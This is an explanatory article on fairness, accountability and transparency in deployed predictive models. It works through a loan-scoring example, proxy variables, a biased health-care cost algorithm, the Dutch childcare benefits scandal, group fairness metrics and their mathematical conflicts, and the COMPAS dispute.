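# Fairness, accountability and transparency in deployed predictive models: representative data, biased outcomes and explanation methods such as SHAP

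## What do fairness, accountability and transparency ask of a predictive model?

Researchers, regulators and the public demand fairness, accountability and transparency from predictive models. A predictive model is a program, fitted to past cases, that turns facts about a person into a score or a decision. Banks use these models to grant and refuse loans, and employers use them to filter CVs. ACM FAccT, the main academic conference on the subject, also lists insurance, healthcare, parole, social security and immigration as areas where they are used. Many are statistical formulas of a kind that has hardly changed in decades. A large language model is also a predictive model in this sense when an employer uses it to rank job applicants.

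Institutions have good reasons to want these models. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) acknowledges that statistical models have predicted more accurately than experienced professionals in many head-to-head comparisons on fixed tasks. It cites a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was both more accurate and less racially disparate. But it cautions that a rule drawn from past cases is only as good as those cases, and cases about people usually reflect the prejudices and inequalities of their time.

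### One loan application

A hypothetical bank has a table of 100,000 closed loans, with one loan per row. Most of the columns are features, the inputs to the model. They hold what the bank knew about the borrower on the day of the application, such as income, existing debt, missed payments and postcode. One further column holds the label, the recorded outcome the model has to predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not.

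Someone had to choose that label. Lenders invented "creditworthiness" for lending, as Barocas and colleagues point out, and it is not an inherent trait like height. The bank could count a borrower as bad after one missed payment or only after a year of them, and each definition would classify the same people differently.

Next the bank trains the model. In a simple version, the score is a weighted sum of the features, r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and training means finding good weights. A standard method, least squares, picks the weights that minimize the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all past borrowers, where xᵢ is the set of features for borrower i and yᵢ is that borrower's label. Other models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible formula. For any set of features, the score that minimizes squared error is the share of people with those features who repaid.

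A new applicant asks for $10,000, and the model returns a score of 0.76. If the score is accurate, about 76 of every 100 applicants with similar records repay. The bank still needs a threshold, a score above which it lends, and this depends on how much it earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. If a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $4,000, lending breaks even when 1,000 × p = 4,000 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of repayment. This gives p = 0.8, so the bank refuses the applicant. A lender that earns the same $1,000 but loses only $2,000 on a default would break even at about 0.67 and would approve the same person.

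If the score is right and the bank refuses 100 such applicants, it turns away about 76 people who would have repaid. The bank could not identify those 76 from the same features, even with a better calculation.

### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. Barocas and colleagues warn that deleting it from the table before training, as a precaution, can be ineffective and even harmful because other columns may be correlated with it.

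Suppose that in the bank's records Black borrowers repaid less often than white borrowers, for whatever reason, and that a model trained with a race column gives that column some weight. The bank deletes the column and trains again. The new model fits slightly less well, and least squares compensates for the missing column by shifting weight to others that correlate with race, such as postcode where neighbourhoods are segregated. Postcode is then a proxy, a feature or combination of features from which a protected attribute can be guessed. If the remaining features together predict race accurately enough, the second model gives people nearly the same scores as the first.

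Many features that each weakly predict a person's sex can together act as a proxy for it. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and their averages on each of n features differ by d within-group standard deviations. Suppose also that the features are normally distributed and independent within each group. The best possible guess at a person's sex is then right with probability Φ(d√n / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.2, one feature gives 54% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss. A hundred such features give 84%, and four hundred, which a browsing history easily holds, give 98%.

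A system can produce racial disparities without anyone intending it. A 2016 investigation of the neighbourhoods Amazon had picked for free same-day delivery found that, in many US cities, the share of Black residents who lived in one was less than half the share of white residents who did. Amazon replied that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost and that race was not an explicit factor. Outsiders do not know how far the system relied on machine learning, according to Barocas and colleagues, but the disparity existed either way.

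An exception is a short, hand-picked list of nearly independent features, which may contain no good proxy. Even then, deletion can do harm. In medicine, for instance, the right drug sometimes depends on race because race is correlated with an underlying cause. Deletion also creates a practical problem for the bank, because comparing approval rates between groups later requires the deleted column.

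### What each principle asks

Fairness concerns how benefits and errors fall on groups and individuals. The bank's model refuses some people who would have repaid and approves some who then default. If the wrongful refusals fall mostly on one group, that group bears most of the harm from the bank's caution. Barocas and colleagues ask whether any such disparity is justified and whether it is harmful, and they concede that neither question usually has a simple answer. Researchers have proposed dozens of numerical fairness measures, several of which conflict. Fairness to individuals can depend more on the grounds for a decision than on its accuracy. Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges are reluctant to lengthen a sentence because of youth, since they regard young people as less culpable. A model built purely for accuracy will not account for culpability unless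 its developers add it.

Accountability means that someone must answer for the outcome, justify it and put it right. Much of the literature starts from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, in which the political scientist Mark Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship in which one party, the actor, owes an account of its conduct to another, the forum. The forum may question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, find that this definition leaves four things to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. For the loan, the bank might be accountable to the applicant or to an ombudsman for wrongful refusals, whenever an applicant complains.

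Bovens's definition covers only consequences for the actor, which may not help the person refused. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, a guide for developers and product managers, also includes a duty to mitigate harm. In an article reposted by The Living Library, people who drafted such principles call for someone with the authority to deal with a system's harmful effects promptly.

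Transparency means that the right people can find out what they need to know. Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly, to mean information about a model's inner workings and training data. That leaves out much that matters in the loan example, such as who picked the label and why the threshold is 0.8. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight purposes that transparency can serve, from debugging a system to persuading a customer to buy, and distinguishes an explanation's audience from its beneficiary. A bank, for example, could benefit from soothing a refused applicant with an empty explanation. Weller describes a 1978 experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they said they needed to make copies, which explains nothing.

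### Meeting one principle and failing another

Suppose the bank publishes the model's features, weights and threshold. The applicant who scored 0.76 can see that the formula subtracted 0.08 for living in a certain district, and that the score would otherwise have been 0.84, enough for the loan. Suppose also that most of the district's residents are Black, and that the formula subtracts the 0.08 because of defaults after a factory closed years ago, although residents now repay as often as anyone else with the same income and debts. The model is then unfair even though it is completely transparent.

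Nobody outside the bank could have found the fault without disclosure, but finding it does not correct it. The branch clerk cannot override the score. The bank's managers say the software supplier chose the features, and the supplier says the bank provided the data. Cooper and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands", a phrase from Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work on computing and responsibility. They hold that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

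If the bank instead drops the subtraction but keeps the model and its inputs secret, errors fall evenly across groups, but an applicant whose credit file contains a stranger's debts is refused and never learns why. The group statistics don't reveal this problem. If the bank leaves the model unchanged but reviews every disputed refusal and compensates every mistake, it answers for each case, but the model still makes most of its mistakes in one district. Residents there have to complain to get what others get at once.

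More disclosure is not always better. Weller notes that publishing all code and data can help people game the rules and can expose personal records in the training data, and argues for treating transparency as a means to other ends. In the loan example, those ends are a fair decision and someone who will correct a bad one, and they require giving different information to different people.

### Who needs to know what

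Any deployed model involves four roles. The developer, whom EU law calls the "provider", builds the model, and the deployer uses it on people. The person affected bears the consequences of the decision. The auditor, who may work for a regulator, a court or an outside body, checks the work of the developer and the deployer. One organisation can hold two roles, as when a bank builds and uses its own model. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles instead and includes a loan application among its cases.

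Developers need to know how a model reaches its outputs, because a model can be accurate overall while using a bad method. Weller describes an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in testing but relied on the snow in the background. The bank's developers might similarly find that their model relies mainly on postcode.

The deployer needs to know what the score means, which population the past cases came from, and how many errors of each kind to expect at a given threshold. Tomsett and colleagues also divide the deployer into two roles. At the lender, senior staff set the rule and customer-facing staff tell applicants the result, so the employee who talks to the applicant may be unable to explain or change the decision.

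An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, whether the bank used correct facts, how to challenge the decision and what would lead to a better one next time. But the bank may fear that an applicant who understands the score too well will game it. Auditors need the most information. They need stored inputs and a record of each step to reconstruct a decision after something has gone wrong, and outcomes for thousands of people, broken down by group, to test for unfairness. A refused applicant could do little with this information and has no right to see other people's records.

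Past borrowers, whose records trained the model, fall outside the four roles unless they apply again. Tomsett and colleagues count them separately and note that they may not know about the model.

### How the three came to be named together

The three words first appeared together in the title of a December 2014 workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, at the conference now called NeurIPS. Earlier that year, a White House review of "big data" had warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it, and had called for more technical expertise to stop it. In response, the organisers asked the machine-learning community for formal definitions of fairness, classifiers that people could interpret, and practical ways to test existing systems against a policy.

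The workshop became a series known as FAT/ML, and related series began in recommender systems and language processing. These workshops led to a full conference at New York University's law school in February 2018. Its organisers announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 attendees for FAT* (2018). Sebastian Benthall explained in an essay on that first meeting that the asterisk is a wildcard, showing that the conference had a wider scope than the earlier workshops. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, in 2019, and its organisers renamed it ACM FAccT immediately after the 2020 meeting. The ninth conference, in Montréal in 2026, received a record 985 submissions and accepted 325, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026).

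Fairness has received more attention than accountability or transparency. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the FAccT conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that 69% dealt with fairness, against 26% each for transparency and accountability. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between groups, and few examined whether procedures were fair. The accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools and industry standards, and rarely discussed regulation or its enforcement. Many papers also relied on the same few datasets. Of the 75 that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used the same census income data, 13 used the same risk scores for American defendants, and 8 used the same records of German loan applicants. Only 23 of all the papers classified, about one in ten, used original empirical data.

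## How does bias get into a model, and whom does it harm?

Here, a model is biased when its errors or burdens fall systematically on one group. In the loan example, bias can enter when the bank chooses a label, collects past cases, picks features, fits a formula or acts on the scores. It helps to consider these steps separately, because fixing a fault in one doesn't fix a fault in another.

### The choice of what to predict

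A model can only predict something that someone has recorded, and institutions often care about things that nobody records. For example, a hospital wants to know which patients need care, but insurance files show what their care cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that uses cost as a stand-in for need. American health systems use the algorithm to pick patients for "care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

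Outsiders can rarely examine such a product, but at one large academic hospital the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, as well as data on the patients' later health. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white, using records from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

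Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar scores, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

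The algorithm did, however, predict costs with little racial bias. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The gap in illness arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on transport, work and childcare obstacles, on doctors' perceptions of Black patients and on distrust of the health system, but they could not determine from their own data how much each factor contributed.

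To isolate the effect of the label, they trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
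| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group but made the spending forecast less accurate. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients in its national data and confirmed the disparity, counting 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

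A perfectly representative sample would not have removed the fault. A model trained on cost estimates E[cost | features], the average cost of patients with a given set of features. Adding patients or matching each group's true proportion makes that estimate more precise, but it remains an estimate of spending. The experiment supports this, because all three models used the same random sample of the hospital's own patients, in which each group appeared in roughly its true proportion, and the cost model still had the smallest share of Black patients among its highest-scoring patients. That share was 14.1%, lower than the 17.7% for the commercial algorithm, which its manufacturer had trained on national data.

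Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

### The recording of labels

The hospital's cost records were accurate, but the mistake was using them to measure need. Label bias, by contrast, is systematic error in the recorded outcomes of one group. For example, police records include only the crimes that officers detected or heard about, and that depends partly on where officers look. Hiring models often learn from supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices.

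Suppose 10% of benefit claims are wrong in each of two towns, but inspectors catch 80% of the errors in one town and only 40% in the other. The records then show error rates of 8% and 4%. A model that fits those records well will wrongly rate claims from the first town as twice as risky. It will still look accurate in ordinary testing, because the developer compares its predictions with other records from the same inspectors.

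### The sampling of cases

The bank's 100,000 closed loans might include only 100 to people who had recently arrived in the country. If 80% of recent arrivals repay in the long run, the rate among 100 of them could easily be from 72% to 88% by chance. With 10,000 such borrowers, the range would shrink to about 79% to 81%. Recent arrivals also have little influence on the weights, because least squares adds up the errors of all borrowers and only one in a thousand of those errors is theirs.

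*The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of software that struggles to detect Black people's faces. Kusner and Loftus think the developers of such software probably trained it mostly on white faces. This is plausible, but the failure alone does not prove it, since poor cameras or lighting could also contribute.

Even a large sample can be misleading. The bank's table omits everyone it refused. If loan officers once accepted recent arrivals only when an interview went exceptionally well, and did not record the interview, then the arrivals in the table were safer borrowers than their recorded features suggest. A model trained on them will underestimate the risk that later arrivals default, and some of them will take on loans they cannot repay.

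### Features that stand in for groups or measure them unequally

Postcode acted as a proxy for race in the loan example. A person's choice of words can similarly reveal their gender or upbringing, according to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018).

A feature can also measure the same thing more accurately in one group than in another. Parole models often use a person's number of previous offences. Kusner and Loftus point out that this number reflects biased policing as well as behaviour, and that some innocent people plead guilty because a plea is more likely to shorten the sentence. Two people who behaved the same way can therefore have different records.

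The hospital data have a similar flaw. Black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients (an average of 1.90 against 1.20), but made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94) and more emergency visits. A model that treated outpatient visits as a sign of illness would rank the two groups in the wrong order. Dropping every feature with such a flaw would leave very little to predict from, so developers have to know how each feature came to be recorded.

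### One formula for groups that differ

Even with correct labels, a good sample and accurate features, a single formula can predict poorly for a group in which the features relate differently to the outcome. Suppose that 10% of the bank's borrowers are recent graduates, and that a fifth of the graduates and a fifth of the other borrowers moved house last year. Among the other borrowers, a move often follows a divorce or a lost job, and 78% of those who moved repay, compared with 90% of those who stayed. Among graduates, a move usually means a new job, and 90% of those who moved repay, compared with 75% of those who stayed.

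A model whose only input is whether someone moved will score everyone who moved at 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.792 and everyone else at 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.885. The bank, whose threshold is 0.8, will refuse loans to graduates who moved, although 90% of them would repay, and lend to graduates who stayed, although only 75% would.

To solve this, a simple weighted sum needs a separate weight for moving in each group. Adding only a column for "recent graduate" is not enough, because its weight raises or lowers all graduates' scores by the same amount, so those who moved still score below those who stayed.

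### Use in the world and the next round of data

Once an institution acts on a model's scores, its decisions affect which outcomes it can record. This can create a feedback loop, in which the model's output shapes the data used to retrain it.

Suppose a city makes 1,000 fraud checks a year across two districts, and 5% of claims are fraudulent in each. Because of an old suspicion, inspectors make 600 checks in the first district and 400 in the second, and find 30 and 20 frauds. A model trained on the number of frauds found will recommend the same 60:40 split next year, and the results will seem to confirm a difference that does not exist. If the city instead sends all its checks to the district with more recorded fraud, it will record no new fraud in the second district. Dividing the original fraud counts by the number of checks would have shown the same 5% rate in both districts.

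In lending, the feedback loop exposes only one kind of error. If a bank's scores are too high for some group, defaults will reveal the error, but if they are too low, the bank refuses those people and never finds out that they would have repaid.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation which found that PredPol, a crime prediction system, disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. Either a feedback loop or biased starting data could produce this pattern. Telling them apart would require a measure of crime that does not depend on where police patrol.

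### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the government, worried about fraud, enforced the scheme more and more harshly from 2011. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to decide which applications its staff should check.

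The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen: De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). The tax authority had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, to give each application a score between 0 and 1. Caseworkers reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see which indicators had raised the score. They could withhold payment and ask for documents.

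One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which the model did not include. The regulator found the use of nationality unlawful, because less intrusive data would have been enough, and discriminatory, because nothing justified the difference in treatment. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, as Computable reported.

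The regulator inspected the model's scorecards and found no risk indicator for dual nationality. A Dutch citizen with a second nationality counted simply as Dutch. However, a news report in the AI Incident Database lists dual nationality as a major risk indicator.

When the tax authority checked a family, a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own contribution was enough for it to reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. If staff had labelled parents as fraudsters and the debt exceeded €3,000, the tax authority also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and then refused to let them repay in instalments. Amnesty International describes evictions, bankruptcies, illness and divorces. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. A parliamentary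 committee concluded in December 2020 that families had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government fell the following month.

The model helped officials choose whom to check, but it did not set the penalty. A family picked at random would have faced the same demand for full repayment over a missing signature. Politicians and the tax authority made the enforcement policy, caseworkers applied the fraud label, and until 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the strict recovery as lawful. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

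A special anti-fraud team that worked by hand selected people even more unevenly than the model did. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute, compared the treatment of 527,838 recipients in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). In 2014 the model selected 2.69% of recipients of foreign origin and 0.33% of those of Dutch origin, a ratio of about eight. The anti-fraud team investigated 1.05% and 0.07%, a ratio of about fifteen. Across all the kinds of check the institute studied, officials or automated rules selected 21.38% of recipients of foreign origin, and the model picked only about one in eight of those people.

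These figures show a disparity, but the institute states that it did not examine the causes. The gaps remained when it compared people of the same sex, with similar numbers of children or with the same type of childcare. It did not control for income or for how often applications actually contained errors. The nationality indicator cannot explain the whole disparity, because the model selected 1.43% of Dutch citizens with a second nationality, over four times the rate for people of Dutch origin, and the indicator did not distinguish between these two groups. Other indicators may have acted as proxies for origin, or the groups may have differed in ways that affected their applications.

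It is also unclear whether a feedback loop made matters worse. The tax authority kept retraining the model on new examples. If these came mainly from applications the model had selected, it could have kept selecting similar applications because of its own earlier choices. But in October 2018 the tax authority dropped the nationality indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. It stopped using the model in 2019.

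Similar complaints continue outside the Netherlands. In 2024 Amnesty International warned that Danish fraud-detection algorithms exposed welfare recipients to excessive monitoring and discrimination (Fortune, *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground*, 2024). The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* (2025) reported that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia were still using systems that appeared to flag some groups disproportionately. In Denmark and France, nationality or low income raised a person's risk score. This evidence comes from campaign groups and journalists, not from courts or official inquiries, and it shows more clearly who gets flagged than how many of them are innocent. In the Netherlands, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in May 2026 because of the risk of discrimination (NL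 Times, 2026).

### The kinds of harm

Some people lose an opportunity, such as a loan, a job or a place on a course. Baumann describes a system at Austria's public employment service that gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. This kind of harm is easy to overlook because a refused applicant seldom learns that a different model would have accepted them, and the institution has no record of how that person would have done.

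Wrongful suspicion is more visible, and it forces people to prove their innocence. The Dutch parents had to do so without knowing what they were accused of. In American courts, the risk score COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

Worse service means that a person still gets the service but benefits less from it. Face-detection software that misses Black faces gives Black users worse service, and the health-care algorithm did the same to Black patients. Those it ranked too low kept their doctors and insurance but missed out on extra nursing. They received no refusal that they could appeal, and most would not have known that they had been scored.

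A model can harm people's dignity even when nobody loses money or a service. Loftus and colleagues cite a study in which Google searches for names more common among Black people brought up advertisements suggesting that the person had been arrested. The pattern alone does not show whether advertisers, Google's system or users' clicks were responsible, but the insult is the same whatever the cause. Dutch parents suffered this harm as well as financial losses when officials called them fraudsters. The government announced a fixed sum in compensation in January 2021, and Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered no effective redress for the discrimination itself.

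## How is fairness measured, and why do the measures conflict?

An auditor counts a model's correct and incorrect decisions in each group to find out whether the model harms one group more than another. The auditor can calculate several rates from these counts, and two groups often differ on one rate even when they match on another.

### Counting errors

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 applicants would repay, compared with 400 in group B. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, is therefore 60% in A and 40% in B. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

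A true positive (TP) is an approved applicant who would repay, and a false positive (FP) is an approved applicant who would default. A false negative (FN) is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a true negative (TN) is a refused applicant who would have defaulted.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 480 / 600 = 80% | 320 / 400 = 80% |
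| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 80 / 400 = 20% | 120 / 600 = 20% |
| Approval rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 560 / 1,000 = 56% | 440 / 1,000 = 44% |
| Precision (PPV, positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | 480 / 560 = 86% | 320 / 440 = 73% |

Each common group measure requires one or two of these rates to be equal across groups. In the formulas below, D = 1 means that the bank approves, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group.

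- Demographic parity means equal approval rates: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
- Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Equalised odds means equal opportunity plus equal false positive rates, which is the same equation with Y = 0.
- Predictive parity means equal precision: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

The bank's model satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity.

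Calibration applies to the score, before the bank sets a threshold. A score is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and every group g, so that in each group, 76% of the people who score 0.76 repay. A calibrated score can still give unequal precision. If the bank approves everyone above 0.8, the approved applicants in one group may mostly score about 0.95 and those in the other about 0.82.

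### Treating similar people similarly

A model can satisfy all of these measures and still treat particular people arbitrarily. For example, the bank could draw lots to choose which 120 good borrowers in group A to refuse. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. One formal version defines a distance d(x, y) that is small when applicants x and y are alike in the ways that matter for a loan. Their scores, r(x) and r(y), may differ by no more than that distance: |r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y). The rule suits scores better than decisions, because any threshold separates people who are nearly identical. With a threshold of 0.8, the bank refuses an applicant who scores 0.799 and accepts one who scores 0.801.

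Deciding who is similar is difficult. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debts and each missed one payment, one because of a hospital stay and the other through carelessness. They are identical if the distance measure includes only what the bank recorded, but quite different if it also includes the reason. If the measure includes postcode, the model may score residents of two districts differently and still pass the test. People have to settle these questions before they can test the model, and they will often disagree for the same reasons they disagree about fairness in general.

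### The four-fifths guideline

The approval rates in the loan example have a ratio of 44 / 56 = 0.79. Under the American *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2024 edition), if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact", and the employer is expected to show that its selection method is valid for the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted the guidelines with three other agencies in 1978. They cover jobs, not loans, but researchers also use the ratio in other fields.

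The ratio is a crude test. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on few people. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations in which the rule often signalled adverse impact even though the groups did not differ. For example, if every applicant in two groups of 20 has a 50% chance of selection, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's more than 40% of the time. The ratio can also hide a large disparity. If a bank approves 99% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.97, but the bank refuses the second group four times as often.

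The guidelines may not last. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results alone and so push employers to make decisions by race. The guidelines were still in effect then, but according to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to issue a final withdrawal in November 2026, effective in January 2027. That withdrawal would not change how other agencies apply them. Employers still have reason to monitor their results, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) also cautions that the opinion does not give employers permission to stop monitoring.

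### Why the measures conflict

A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR). In the loan example this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the gap between 56% and 44%. Equalised odds and demographic parity can therefore both hold only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, in which case the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. Better prediction does not resolve the conflict, since a perfect model would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67, which is further below four-fifths than the imperfect model's 0.79.

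Precision conflicts with equalised odds in a similar way. Out of N applicants, TPR × p × N are true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N are false positives. Dividing the second number by the first gives the ratio of bad loans to good ones among the approved, which is also (1 − PPV) / PPV:

(1 − PPV) / PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

Rearranged, this becomes:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

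For group A, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.20, which matches its false positive rate. If the bank wants the same 86% precision in group B and keeps the true positive rate at 80%, group B's false positive rate has to be 0.67 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.09, because p / (1 − p) is only 0.67 in that group. The model would have to approve about 53 of the 600 people in B who would default, instead of 120. The false positive rates would then be 20% in group A and 9% in group B, and group B's approval rate would drop from 44% to 37%.

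Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that a model with equal precision in two groups cannot also have equal true positive and false positive rates if the base rates differ. The exception is when precision is 100% in both groups, because both false positive rates are then zero whatever the base rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and people who would not repay also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

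Let u be the average score of people who would repay and v the average score of people who would not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × u + (1 − p) × v, or v = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − u). If two groups have the same u and v but different p, this equation can hold for both only when u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so accepting small differences does not avoid the conflict. Their theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement. When base rates are equal, some score always meets all three conditions, but it may be the same for everybody and so useless for distinguishing between people.

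### The COMPAS dispute

These results appeared during an argument about the COMPAS risk score, which courts use in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Its vendor, Northpointe, designed it to predict whether a person will commit a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and matched the pre-trial scores to later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as "higher risk".

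Here, a "positive" is a prediction that someone will reoffend, so a false positive harms the defendant. "Reoffending" means a new arrest. The table is calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
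| Reoffenders rated low risk (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk defendants who reoffended (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the score was unbiased because a higher-risk rating was about equally predictive for both groups, and that unequal error rates naturally result when groups have different distributions of scores. ProPublica accepted the statistical point but called it "not the whole story" because it left out how the errors look to defendants.

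Both sides were describing the same mistakes with different denominators. COMPAS wrongly rated 805 Black defendants as higher risk, which is 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of the 2,174 whom COMPAS rated higher risk. The 349 white defendants with the same wrong rating were 23% and 41% of the corresponding white groups. These percentages are easy to confuse, and ProPublica's response does so when it describes 45% of higher-risk Black defendants as misclassified, since the figure for that group is 37%.

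With base rates of 51% and 39% and roughly equal precision, some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable, but it could be divided between false positives and false negatives in different ways. Chouldechova calculated that if both groups had the white defendants' precision of 59%, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate would require COMPAS to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, instead of 28%.

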